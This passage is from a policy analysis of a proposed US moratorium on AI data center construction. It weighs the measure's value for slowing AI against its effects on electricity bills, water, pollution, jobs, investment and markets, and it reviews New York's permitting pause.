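The 2023 open letter said a pause in training should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". Hinton and fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported the later call to prohibit superintelligence, under which the ban could not end without strong public support. Neither calls for a halt to data center construction, so a person could sign both and still think the Moratorium Act was the wrong way to slow AI.

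The best reason to target construction is that outsiders can see it. A gigawatt campus shows up in satellite images, permits and utility records, but nobody can tell from outside whether a company is training a dangerous model. Epoch AI says its estimates of a site's hardware power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Inspectors with legal access could make much more accurate estimates. A construction freeze also doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which models are dangerous, a judgment that researchers often get wrong.

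The moratorium's drawback is that it is poorly targeted. It would block a new site that serves customer-support chatbots but allow a leading developer to train its most powerful model yet in an existing building. A limit on the largest training runs would be harder to verify, but it would restrict the activity that most worries people like Hinton and leave hospitals, universities and small companies free to expand.

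Some safety researchers also worry that a freeze would create an "overhang." Companies would save money, reserve chips and develop better methods during the freeze, and could use them all at once when it ended. In the example above, if builders returned to the old growth path within a year of a three-year freeze, US compute would grow more than sixfold in that year instead of roughly doubling. That jump would give regulators and safety teams less time to react than steady growth would.

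A jump of that size is unlikely because builders would have to add about 80 GW in a year, and BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data center demand in one year. On-site gas turbines could add some power, but not nearly enough. A smaller jump is plausible, especially if companies used the freeze to get permits and order equipment. That jump would be more dangerous if Congress had simply repealed the freeze than if it had met the bill's conditions, because under those conditions new AI products would need approval before release.

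The heads of the leading AI companies worry instead that others might not stop. Amodei and Demis Hassabis want other countries to slow down too, as the bill's findings acknowledge. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the leading developers needed "some degree of coordination". All three have a commercial interest in not stopping alone, but wanting others to stop too is sensible, because a pause gives everyone less time if only one country observes it than if all do.

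Section 4 is the only part of the bill that addresses that condition. It would restrict sales of American AI chips to push other countries to pass similar laws. But it doesn't direct the president to negotiate with China or any other country, and it offers nothing to a government that agrees to slow down but doesn't meet every requirement. A country that halted its largest training runs would still be barred from buying the chips if it had no plan to share AI companies' wealth. Congress could fix this by letting the Commerce Department exempt countries that join a verified pause, which would give China something to gain from an agreement.

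## Effects on electricity bills, water and pollution

Frank Pallone and Josh Hawley want a moratorium mainly because of power bills and, in Pallone's case, pollution. Their argument could hold even if a freeze didn't slow AI. The argument about bills is strong in the mid-Atlantic, where data centers' demand already costs a typical household up to about $10 a month, and weaker in most of the country. The savings from a freeze would come mostly from avoiding future increases, and some would take years to arrive.

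### How a data center changes other people's bills

A new data center can raise other people's bills by using up spare generating capacity. New power plants take years to plan and connect, so existing plants must meet the added demand in the meantime. Grid operators switch on the cheapest plants first, and in regional power markets the most expensive plant they need sets the price paid to all of them. If a data center's demand forces operators to run a costly old plant, the price of power rises for everyone.

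Bills can also rise because a large data center may need new transmission lines and substations, and utilities usually recover the cost through regulated charges that many customers share.

A large customer can also lower bills, because much of what a utility spends on poles, wires and plants stays the same however much power it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so each kilowatt-hour carries 10 cents of fixed cost. A 230 MW data center running around the clock would buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If the new equipment needed to serve it adds $100 million a year to fixed costs, and all customers pay the same rate, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour falls to 9.2 cents. If the equipment adds $300 million, the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour rises to 10.8 cents.

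Other customers do worst if the utility spends the money and the data center never opens. If the utility bought $100 million of new equipment and gained no new sales, those customers would pay 11 cents.

### Capacity prices in the mid-Atlantic

PJM Interconnection runs the grid for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Companies that supply households have to buy a share of this capacity, and they pass the cost on.

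PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) lists prices per megawatt-day, which is one megawatt of capacity for one day. A household whose share of peak demand is 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) pays 0.09 times that price for 30 days of capacity.

| Year beginning in June | Price per MW-day | Household's monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $34.13 | $3.07 |
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.60 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $24.29 |
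| 2026 | $329.17 | $29.63 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $30.01 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $29.25 |

The price rose more than ninefold between 2024 and 2025. Measuring from 2024 helps the case against data centers, because that year's price was the lowest of the seven years before the jump. The price averaged about $85 over those seven years, or $7.64 a month for the same household. The 2028 price is about $22 a month above that average. PJM also began to rate power plants differently in 2025, so prices per megawatt in the older and newer auctions aren't quite comparable.

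Many households pay less than the table suggests. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, which shield their customers from the auction price (PJM, 2026).

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centers account for $6.3 billion, or 38%, of the latest auction's $16.4 billion cost. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%. For the household in the table, 38% of the latest price is about $11 a month. Without data centers, the household would save slightly less than that, because part of the $6.3 billion comes from PJM buying more capacity rather than from a higher price.

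The monitor's figures for total power costs lead to a similar estimate. In the first half of 2026, data centers' effect on capacity charges added $11.11 to each megawatt-hour of wholesale power, about a tenth of the total cost. An average household uses around 880 kilowatt-hours a month, so its monthly share would be just under $10.

The consulting firm E3 reached a similar estimate in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which the industry's Data Center Coalition funded. It found that growth in electricity demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the jump between 2024 and 2025, or about $11 a month for the same household. New market rules and power plant closures were among the other causes.

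These estimates cover only capacity and leave out any effect on transmission or on the price of electricity itself (Utility Dive, 2026). The total cost of wholesale power in PJM rose 50% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. More than half of that increase came from electricity prices, which spiked in January, while transmission costs rose only 6%.

Most of what households are paying for data centers is for ones that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity in advance to meet forecast demand. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers was for unfinished sites, according to Utility Dive. Some of those sites may never open.

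High capacity prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but few have appeared. The July 2026 auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and expansions of existing ones, and it fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability target. A cap that PJM agreed with state governors and federal regulators held the price down. In PJM's simulation without the cap, the price was $554.72 in most of the region, or about $50 a month for the example household.

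PJM blamed the previous year's shortfall on surging data center demand and supply chain problems. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a PJM forecast that summer peak demand will grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030. It also concludes that obstacles outside the market are holding back new supply. If so, higher prices alone won't end the shortage soon.

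### Studies of retail prices

Outside PJM, it is much less clear that data centers have raised bills. *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tracks prices through 2025. Adjusted for inflation, the average US price was only 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010, according to Utility Dive (2026). The largest increases were in California, where spending on wildfire prevention was a major cause, and in the Northeast and mid-Atlantic.

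States with fast-growing demand have often had smaller electricity price increases. Beer and colleagues cite Texas and Virginia as examples and note that the Berkeley researchers found a similar pattern everywhere except in PJM. But this doesn't show that data centers lower prices, since developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to get around this problem by looking for something that influences where data centers go but has no other effect on electricity prices. They chose the length of interstate highway that federal planners had mapped out in each state in 1947, adjusting for population and economic output. Data centers tend to be built near fiber-optic cables, which often follow highways.

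By one estimate, each 10% increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential electricity rates by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, capacity grew by 160% in the average customer's state, which cut rates by an estimated 6%. The proposed explanation is that new demand spread fixed costs over more sales, and that new power plants were cheaper on average than existing ones.

The result is worth taking seriously but fragile. Planned highway mileage only weakly predicts data center growth, although the researchers used a statistical test designed for weak predictors. States with long highways may also differ in other ways that affect electricity prices, such as access to cheap gas or land for wind farms. As Latitude Media points out, the data stop in 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse the effect, and PJM already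 faces those constraints.

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion for a similar period. It linked data centers that opened between 2010 and 2024 to electric utilities' prices and investments, and found that a data center's arrival raised average retail rates by 2.7% and residential rates by 2.1%, or about $3 on a $150 monthly bill. The increase was larger in states with competitive power markets and smaller where utilities made better use of existing equipment, which is consistent with the fixed-cost argument.

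The results may differ partly because the researchers measured prices at different levels. An increase at one utility can disappear in a statewide average, so the study by Meeks and colleagues is probably the better guide for people who live near a data center. Both estimates are small compared with the capacity price increases in PJM since 2025.

A related dispute is whether other customers subsidize data centers. Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence of past subsidies. One of E3's own studies found that the Amazon data centers it examined paid their utilities an average of $3.4 million more each than they cost to serve. But Cornell researchers estimated that data center operators pay only about 38% of the infrastructure costs linked to their growth, according to *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026). Kury (2026) explains in *It may be almost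 impossible to make data centers pay their "fair share"* that there is no obvious way to calculate that share.

Data centers can raise other customers' bills even if they receive no subsidy and pay all their utility charges, because their demand can push up the market price of power. This has happened in PJM. Laws that make data centers pay for new power lines would do little about this unless they also addressed the shortage of generation.

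### Projections for 2028 and 2030

*Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, models which power plants would run in each hour with and without data centers. It estimates that data centers had already raised wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% nationwide and by more than 10% in the region that includes northern Virginia. In Texas the increase was less than $1 per megawatt-hour, probably because the state had added so much new supply.

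One study projects that data centers could raise wholesale electricity prices by about 20% by 2028 in a moderate scenario. The increase would be about 50% if every planned site opened and ran constantly at full power, which the study considers highly unlikely. Its lower and middle scenarios add $5 to $20 per megawatt-hour, which would cost an average household about $4 to $18 a month if suppliers passed on the whole amount. The model leaves out extra power plants that investors might build in response to high prices. That is reasonable for a forecast to 2028, since new plants often wait more than five years for a grid connection, but it would exaggerate the effect over a decade.

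*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) did account for new power plants and transmission lines. It modeled 371 Texas data center projects that would use 38.9 GW by 2030 and calculated the cheapest way to supply them. In the main case, residential power cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour between May and October, or about $14 a month for an average household. Higher wholesale prices made up 68% of the increase, and transmission charges made up the other 32%. The increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the year's weather.

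The increase depended heavily on where developers put new power plants. It fell to 0.92 cents, or about $8 a month, when Zhou and colleagues allowed gas plants next to the data centers. When they left the data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs, the increase rose to 1.87 cents.

Evidence from both Texas and PJM indicates that power scarcity matters more to households than the cost of new wires. A freeze on data center construction would directly address the demand side of that scarcity.

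### Water

Many data centers get rid of heat by evaporating water. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that relied entirely on this method would evaporate around 0.4 gallons for each kilowatt-hour it used. A 120 MW site cooled this way would evaporate about 1.15 million gallons a day at full power, roughly the indoor water use of 11,000 households.

Other sites use dry coolers, which work like a car radiator. They need very little water but more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially in hot weather. Dry cooling would probably suit a town with a shrinking aquifer, while evaporative cooling might suit a region short of power.

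Food & Water Watch's estimate that cooling AI data centers could take 720 billion gallons of water a year by 2028 is implausibly high. Evaporating that much water would remove the heat from about 1,800 terawatt-hours of electricity, which is ten times what all US data centers used in 2023 and more than 40% of the country's total consumption. Cooling towers also flush out some water to prevent mineral buildup, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. The estimate probably includes water that power plants use to generate the data centers' electricity. Much of that water is used far from the data centers, and the amount depends on the type of power plant.

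Americans take roughly 320 billion gallons of water a day from rivers, lakes and aquifers, so even 720 billion gallons a year would be less than 1% of the national total. The serious problems are local. A million gallons a day is a lot for a small desert town but trivial beside the Great Lakes. A national freeze would apply equally to both places, and would stop dry-cooled sites along with those that use the most water.

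### Air pollution and carbon emissions

Some developers install gas turbines at their data centers because they can't get enough power from the grid quickly. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Catalytic equipment can remove around 90% of the nitrogen oxides, so the harm depends heavily on whether a turbine has it. In Memphis, xAI began running turbines at its first Colossus site in 2024, before the county had issued an air permit for them.

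Data centers also keep diesel generators for power failures. These emit much more nitrogen oxide per kilowatt-hour than a well-controlled gas plant, but they normally run only for tests and emergencies.

The option that raises electricity bills the least can be the worst for people who live near the new power plants. The scenario that nearly halved the bill increase in Texas put 26.9 GW of new gas plants at 44 of the 51 grid locations with data centers. A lawmaker like Hawley, who wants no rate increases, might welcome those plants, while Pallone would want strict limits on them.

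Kay and colleagues estimate that by 2025 data centers were adding between 5 and 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month, depending on how heavily they were used, or roughly 4% to 14% of the emissions from US power plants. At $51 per ton, a moderate estimate of climate damage, they put the cost at $3 billion to $9.7 billion a year. Gas plants met almost all of the extra demand in California and New England, but coal was important in much of the upper Midwest.

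The 56% fossil-fuel share in the December 2025 letter to Congress is close to the average for the whole US grid, so it doesn't show that data centers are unusually dirty. It may still understate how much they add to pollution. Wind, solar and nuclear plants usually produce as much as they can whether or not a data center is running, so coal and gas plants supply most of the extra power in the short run. In the long run, the effect depends on which new plants developers build.

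### Campaign figures on power and prices

The campaign's main figure for power demand is better supported than its figure for water. Food & Water Watch's figure of 300 terawatt-hours a year equals about 7.5% of US electricity consumption in 2023 and is near the low end of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's earlier projection for all data centers in 2028. The group compares this with the electricity used by 28 million households, assuming a normal level of household use.

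Three claims about prices are less reliable:

- **A 21.3% rise in electricity prices from 2021 to 2024.** The December letter's signers mainly blamed data centers, but rates rose by an average of 5.2% a year in this period while core consumer prices rose by 5.8%, according to Watten and colleagues. General inflation can account for the whole national increase.
- **A 267% rise in five years.** Even as a measure of wholesale prices rather than household bills, this is an extreme case. Five years earlier, the pandemic had pushed power prices unusually low, and the estimates by Kay and colleagues suggest that data centers caused only a small part of such a large rise.
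- **More than $9 billion paid by mid-Atlantic ratepayers in a year.** Pallone's figure is plausible as an estimate of capacity charges. The monitor's totals imply that data centers added about $16.6 billion over the first two of the last four auctions. But the money was not a payment for data centers' own electricity, as Pallone described it. It was the extra cost of capacity for all customers, including the data centers.

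The campaign would be on firmer ground if it used the monitor's recent figures for PJM, which are large enough without exaggeration.

### What a freeze would change

A freeze would come too late to have much effect on PJM's capacity prices before 2030. Auctions have already set prices through May 2029, and PJM scheduled the next main auction, which covers the following year, for December 2026, before the new Congress meets. A new law could first influence the main auction for the year beginning in June 2030. PJM can adjust its purchases in smaller auctions before then, but it is already short of capacity, so lower demand would first help fill that gap.

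After that, the effect could be large. PJM's forecast for the latest auction included 21,470 MW of data center demand, of which 16,436 MW was growth not already reflected in its historical data. Keeping half of that growth off the grid would eliminate the 6,831 MW shortfall. Wholesale electricity prices would be affected sooner than capacity prices, because data centers due to open in 2027 and 2028 would not come online.

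The benefit might be smaller in Texas. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, the first quarter of the planned demand caused 0.67 cents of the 1.12-cent increase in wholesale costs. About a fifth of that demand comes from sites that already operate. Taken at face value, this suggests that a freeze would come after much of the increase in wholesale costs, but it could still prevent a good deal of spending on new lines.

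A freeze could also raise some people's bills. Utilities have already committed money to lines and substations for unfinished data centers, and a halt would leave them with those costs but no sales to cover them. Regulators have tried to guard against this. Beer and colleagues counted at least 38 sets of rates for large customers, adopted since 2018, with protections such as minimum payments, exit fees or long contracts. But developers would probably argue that they don't owe the money if Congress has made it illegal to finish the building. The outcome would depend on each contract, though an amendment to the Moratorium Act could require developers to pay.

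A moratorium could also reduce electricity supply, because investors might cancel power plants planned for data centers if the freeze had no end date. That would offset part of the saving on electricity bills. A fixed end date would reduce this risk.

Under a moratorium, existing data centers would keep using power and water, and might use more. Watten and colleagues assume that data centers run at about half of their capacity on average. With no new sites and computing time scarce, operators would have good reason to run the existing ones harder. People living near a working data center would still be exposed to its noise and exhaust.

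## Jobs, investment and the economic cost of a halt

A national freeze on AI data centers would quickly put many construction workers out of a job but eliminate few permanent jobs. Its direct effect on US output would probably be modest, at most about a third of 1%. The greater danger is financial, because high stock prices and a lot of borrowing depend on the boom continuing.

### Construction and company spending

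Data center construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, nearly double the rate a year earlier, according to Census Bureau figures in Peck's *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026). It had risen for 11 months in a row. The Bureau put all US construction at an annual rate of $2,186.1 billion in September, so data centers make up just under 5% of it. Total construction was 2.7% lower than a year earlier even though data center construction had grown by about $50 billion, so all other construction must have shrunk by roughly 5%.

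The construction figures cover buildings and their power and cooling systems, but not the servers, which usually cost more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total capital spending that four companies plan for 2026 at $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. They spent more than $210 billion of it between July and September, 84% more than in the same months of 2025.

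The freeze would put only part of that money at risk, because the four companies also build abroad and Amazon's total includes warehouses. The Moratorium Act leaves unclear whether companies could still install new chips in existing buildings. If they couldn't, most of their spending on AI equipment in the United States would stop along with the construction.

Anirban Basu, chief economist of a contractors' association, expects approved projects to keep construction spending high for the next few quarters, Peck reports. The Moratorium Act would stop those projects too, so spending would drop within weeks.

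### The contribution to economic growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. When a company in Ohio buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to US investment and subtract $1 million for imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. If the company spends $1 million on local electricians and concrete, nearly all of that spending adds to GDP.

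Headlines about AI and growth often don't subtract imported equipment. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) reports the Commerce Department's first estimate that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4%. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credited AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). If Slok's figure counts imported equipment, it would greatly overstate the gain to American output.

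In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn used revised third-quarter data and found that imports of computers and chips took about as much off growth as investment in computers and software added. Analysts quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Imports of AI Equipment Reduced US GDP Growth in the Third Quarter* (2026) estimated that the imports reduced growth by 1.5 percentage points, in a quarter when the economy grew by a revised 4.3%. Some of those imports were early purchases ahead of a tariff due in December, so the third-quarter figures probably overstate the usual effect.

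Chinn's calculation leaves out data center construction, which the freeze would stop. Spending on that construction is $105.2 billion, or about a third of 1% of US GDP, which is a little over $30 trillion a year. Growth in this spending over the past year added about 0.16 percentage points to GDP growth. As a rough estimate, if the freeze stopped all data center construction and none of the workers or materials went to other uses, GDP would fall by about a third of 1%, plus losses at suppliers and local businesses. By comparison, GDP fell by about 4% in the 2007–2009 recession.

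Other construction would replace some of the work lost to a moratorium. Ken Simonson, chief economist of another contractors' group, says that other projects are "being held back" (Obando, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*, 2026). In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker reports that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers and that the chip shortage has pushed up computer prices at an annual rate of 13.1%. A freeze would relieve the shortages of both workers and chips.

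It is less clear that a freeze would revive home building, which fell by 3.3% in the third quarter. Rainey says data centers are crowding it out, while the Associated Press story *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026) attributes the decline to high mortgage rates. If mortgage rates are the problem, freeing up electricians won't help much unless rates also fall. A freeze might lower them, because many economists think borrowing for AI has raised long-term interest rates, although Baker isn't sure they are right.

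The largest cost could come later, if slower AI development delays useful products. If AI would otherwise raise output by 1% within a few years, a seven-month delay would cost around 0.6% of one year's GDP, or $180 billion, which is more than a year's spending on data center construction. A one-year freeze might cause a delay of about that length if companies could keep upgrading their chips. But nobody knows whether 1% is close to the true figure, and Sanders would add that faster automation also harms the workers it replaces.

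### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers employ far more people during construction than in operation. When Louisiana announced Meta's site in December 2024, the state expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 permanent jobs for an initial investment of $10 billion, or $20 million per permanent job. At Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, about 4,000 people have worked on construction, and the company promised at least 1,000 permanent jobs. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens.

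These ratios support the sponsors' argument that the industry creates few lasting jobs. Meta's Louisiana site would have about one permanent job for every 3 MW. At that rate, a one-year freeze that prevented 10 GW of growth would mean about 3,300 fewer permanent jobs nationwide. Smaller sites employ more people per megawatt, but even at three times Meta's rate, the loss would be only about 10,000 jobs in a workforce of about 160 million.

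The loss of construction jobs would be much larger. US construction employs a little over 8 million people, so if data centers used as much labor per dollar as other projects, they would account for about 400,000 jobs. The true number is probably lower because transformers, generators and chillers take up much of the budget, but it could still be in the hundreds of thousands.

Gioino reports that building trades unions see data centers as a major source of jobs, and they have a strong objection to a halt. An electrician makes a career out of a series of temporary projects, and the boom supplies a long series of well-paid ones. Supporters of a halt can point out that these jobs are temporary, but that is true of almost every construction job.

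The sponsors offer these unions a union-labor rule for later data centers, which could be worth a lot to their members if construction resumed within a year or two. But the freeze could last much longer, and the bill provides no income for workers during it. Many would find other work because construction labor is scarce, though perhaps for less money or far from home. The unions would be more likely to support the bill, which is intended partly to protect workers from AI, if it provided pay for workers laid off because of the freeze.

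The country as a whole may lose few jobs from a local moratorium, since blocked projects can move to more welcoming places, as Gioino notes. A national freeze would prevent them from moving elsewhere in the country, so it would affect jobs much more than experience with local halts might suggest.

### Tax revenue and subsidies

Local governments often benefit financially from data centers, which pay property tax on expensive buildings and equipment but add few children to local schools. Virginia's audit commission found that data centers provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in five localities with established data center industries. A county near the top of that range would have to raise other taxes or cut services if the money disappeared.

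State governments often give up revenue to attract the same projects. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers saved companies $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year this way.

Sales tax exemptions for data centers can cost states a lot because the equipment is expensive. A developer that buys $10 billion of servers in a state with a 6% sales tax would normally owe $600 million. If the state waives the tax and the site has 500 permanent workers, the exemption costs $1.2 million per permanent job. The company may claim the exemption again when it replaces the servers a few years later.

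That calculation is fair only if the developer would have come without the exemption. A state that refuses to offer one may lose the project to a neighbor and collect nothing, which is why so many states offer them. National rules address this problem better than state-by-state restraint. The bill's ban on subsidies for later data centers would let every state stop bidding at once, and developers would still have to build somewhere. But Congress could try to ban the subsidies without freezing construction first.

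The freeze would not immediately reduce the taxes that existing data centers pay, but it might over several years, because servers lose taxable value as they age. If the ban on upgrades stopped companies from replacing old servers, a county that relied on taxing computer equipment would lose revenue even if every data center stayed open.

### The stock market fall of 5 November

Two days after the election, technology stocks had their worst day in 19 months. The Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted toward technology companies, fell 5.5%, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). The broader S&P 500 fell 4.4%, as KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) recorded. The companies that sell to data center builders, or that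 depend on building more sites themselves, mostly fell much further than the technology giants:

| Type of company | Fall on 5 November |
|---|---|
| Chip designers | AMD 17%, Nvidia 9% |
| Data center operators | Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, more than 14% each |
| Specialist AI cloud companies | Nebius 15%, CoreWeave 10% |
| Power equipment | GE Vernova 7.4% |
| Large technology companies | Microsoft 3.6%, Amazon 2.2%, Alphabet 2.2% |

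Reuters attributed the fall mainly to fears that the Democratic victories would slow construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028. Investors were at least as worried about new governors as about Congress. Michael O'Rourke of the brokerage JonesTrading pointed to the governorships Democrats had won, and a slowdown in Texas was a particular concern.

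The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation. On 4 November, when investors already knew the results, the Dow Jones index had its best day after a midterm election in 44 years. But the stocks most exposed to construction fell that day. *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Vistra, which owns power plants, dropped 14% and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, dropped 13%. This suggests that the election hurt these companies, even if it doesn't fully explain the next day's fall.

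Investors had other reasons to sell:

- Higher interest rates had made it expensive to borrow for construction. The Associated Press, in KSL's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling*, reported that this worry had moved AI stocks for months.
- Investors doubted that AI companies would earn enough to justify what they were spending.
- Some AI stocks had doubled or more, and concern had grown that they were too expensive, as ABC News' *From high-flying AI stocks to tariff-hit alcohol companies* (2026) recounts.
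- Weaker earnings at some technology companies added to the selling, according to Gioino.

CoreWeave and Nebius shares had lost at least half their value since 6 October, and most of October's decline came before anyone had voted. The market kept falling after the vote. By 19 November the S&P 500 was 8.2% below its October record, amid worries that the AI boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

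The $2.5 trillion is therefore a poor estimate of what a national moratorium would cost. It includes the effect of other bad news, and investors were reacting to the possibility of pauses in some states. A federal freeze would threaten far more than 30% of the capacity due in 2028, so the stocks in the table would probably fall further if one looked likely to pass.

Lower share prices would also hurt the wider economy. Baker argues that stock market gains have driven recent growth in consumer spending. A common rule of thumb is that people cut their annual spending by about three cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If American households had owned all of the lost $2.5 trillion and the fall had lasted, they would have spent about $75 billion less a year. That is an upper limit, since foreigners own many of the shares, but by this estimate the financial effect of a freeze could be as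 large as the direct loss of construction.

### The risk of overbuilding

Supporters of a halt reply that the boom is dangerous anyway, because companies may be building more data centers than AI revenue can pay for. The debt market gives some support to this view. On 5 November, the annual cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt rose to a record 12.7% of the amount insured, which implies that investors saw a serious risk of default. Baker also thinks AI is a bubble that leaves the economy vulnerable. If so, every month of construction adds to the eventual losses. According to Gioino, some analysts told CNBC that political resistance could deflate the bubble without bursting it.

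The opposite case rests on demand. Customers had already committed to nearly all the capacity under construction in mid-2026, so developers are not building in the hope of finding tenants later. But those commitments depend on the customers' ability to pay, and many of them are counting on rapid growth in their own AI revenue.

A sudden freeze is a bad way to deflate the bubble, even if supporters are right that there is one. A half-finished data center earns nothing, but its owner still owes interest on the construction loan. Stopping hundreds of projects at once could cause the defaults that the freeze was supposed to prevent. Blocking only new projects would limit future overbuilding and let developers finish the sites they have borrowed to build, though it would do less to slow AI in the short run.

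Some of the damage to investment could outlast the freeze. After New York paused permits in July, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said developers had to assume the same could happen anywhere, according to Long and Webb's *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (2026). "The real worry in the industry isn't New York specifically, it is the precedent," he said. A lender who had seen Congress stop projects with valid permits would charge more for the next loan, and might hesitate to finance other useful but unpopular projects, such as power lines.

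Matt Hasan objects that a national moratorium would be blunt as well as costly, and his objection has some merit. The freeze would treat a well-financed site with its own power supply the same as a speculative one that relies on debt and tax breaks.

### Cloud services and the owners of existing sites

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, objects that a halt would create a shortage of cloud services, which hospitals, banks and shops use to store records and run software. Because the freeze would spare ordinary data centers and sites already running, a hospital's records would not go offline. But AI developers and ordinary customers would compete for limited space in buildings that can serve both, so higher prices are much more likely than a breakdown in services.

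Companies that already own data centers would receive those higher prices. Suppose an owner rents out 100 MW for $150 per kilowatt a month, which brings in $180 million a year. If scarcity raised rents by 30%, the owner would collect another $54 million a year without building anything. Tenants with long leases at the old price would benefit first, and owners would charge the higher rents as those leases expired.

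The data center operators whose shares fell by more than 14% on 5 November own existing sites that could earn more under a halt, but much of a young company's value lies in the sites it plans to build, and some have borrowed heavily to build them. Owners with large working sites, little debt and few unfinished projects would gain. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are closer to that description, although they would also lose a great deal of planned growth. They could save hundreds of billions of dollars in capital spending while charging more for the computing power they already have.

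Chipmakers would do badly. Nvidia could sell replacement chips to existing American data centers if the law allowed it, but it would lose sales to new ones, and the export ban would close most of its foreign market for AI chips. Data center demand has also raised the prices that power plant owners receive, and they would lose some of that increase as household bills fell.

A freeze meant to restrain the AI industry would therefore make some of its largest companies more powerful. Sanders wants the public to share in AI companies' wealth, but that is a condition for ending the freeze, so the owners would keep the gains from scarcity while it lasted. A tax on unusually high data center profits during the freeze would address this and could pay to help construction workers who lost their jobs.

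## State and local moratoriums already tried

New York and several hundred cities, towns and counties have paused data centers in some form, and Texas briefly did too. These pauses are weak evidence of how a national moratorium would affect AI development, because a company that can't build in one state can build in another. They are better evidence of how moratoriums work legally and politically. A typical local moratorium stops new applications for six months to a year, which is far milder than the Moratorium Act.

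### New York's executive order

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, signed the country's first statewide moratorium. Her executive order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to set aside applications to build or expand data centers that can draw 50 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order covers only discretionary permits, which officials can refuse after weighing a project's effects, so developers can still get routine registrations.

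The order has large exemptions. It doesn't apply to sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, or to applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July. It also doesn't cover local permits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that a large project needing only a town's zoning approval and building permit might not be affected. It is unclear how many large projects could avoid needing state permits, since large sets of diesel generators and construction near wetlands often require them.

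Governor Hochul's order pausing permits for large data centers in New York sets no end date, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). Many reports call it a one-year moratorium, and Hochul expects it to last about that long. The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes a study of data centers' effects on energy demand, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. The department must also hold a conference on grid connections by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027, but meeting those dates won't end the pause.

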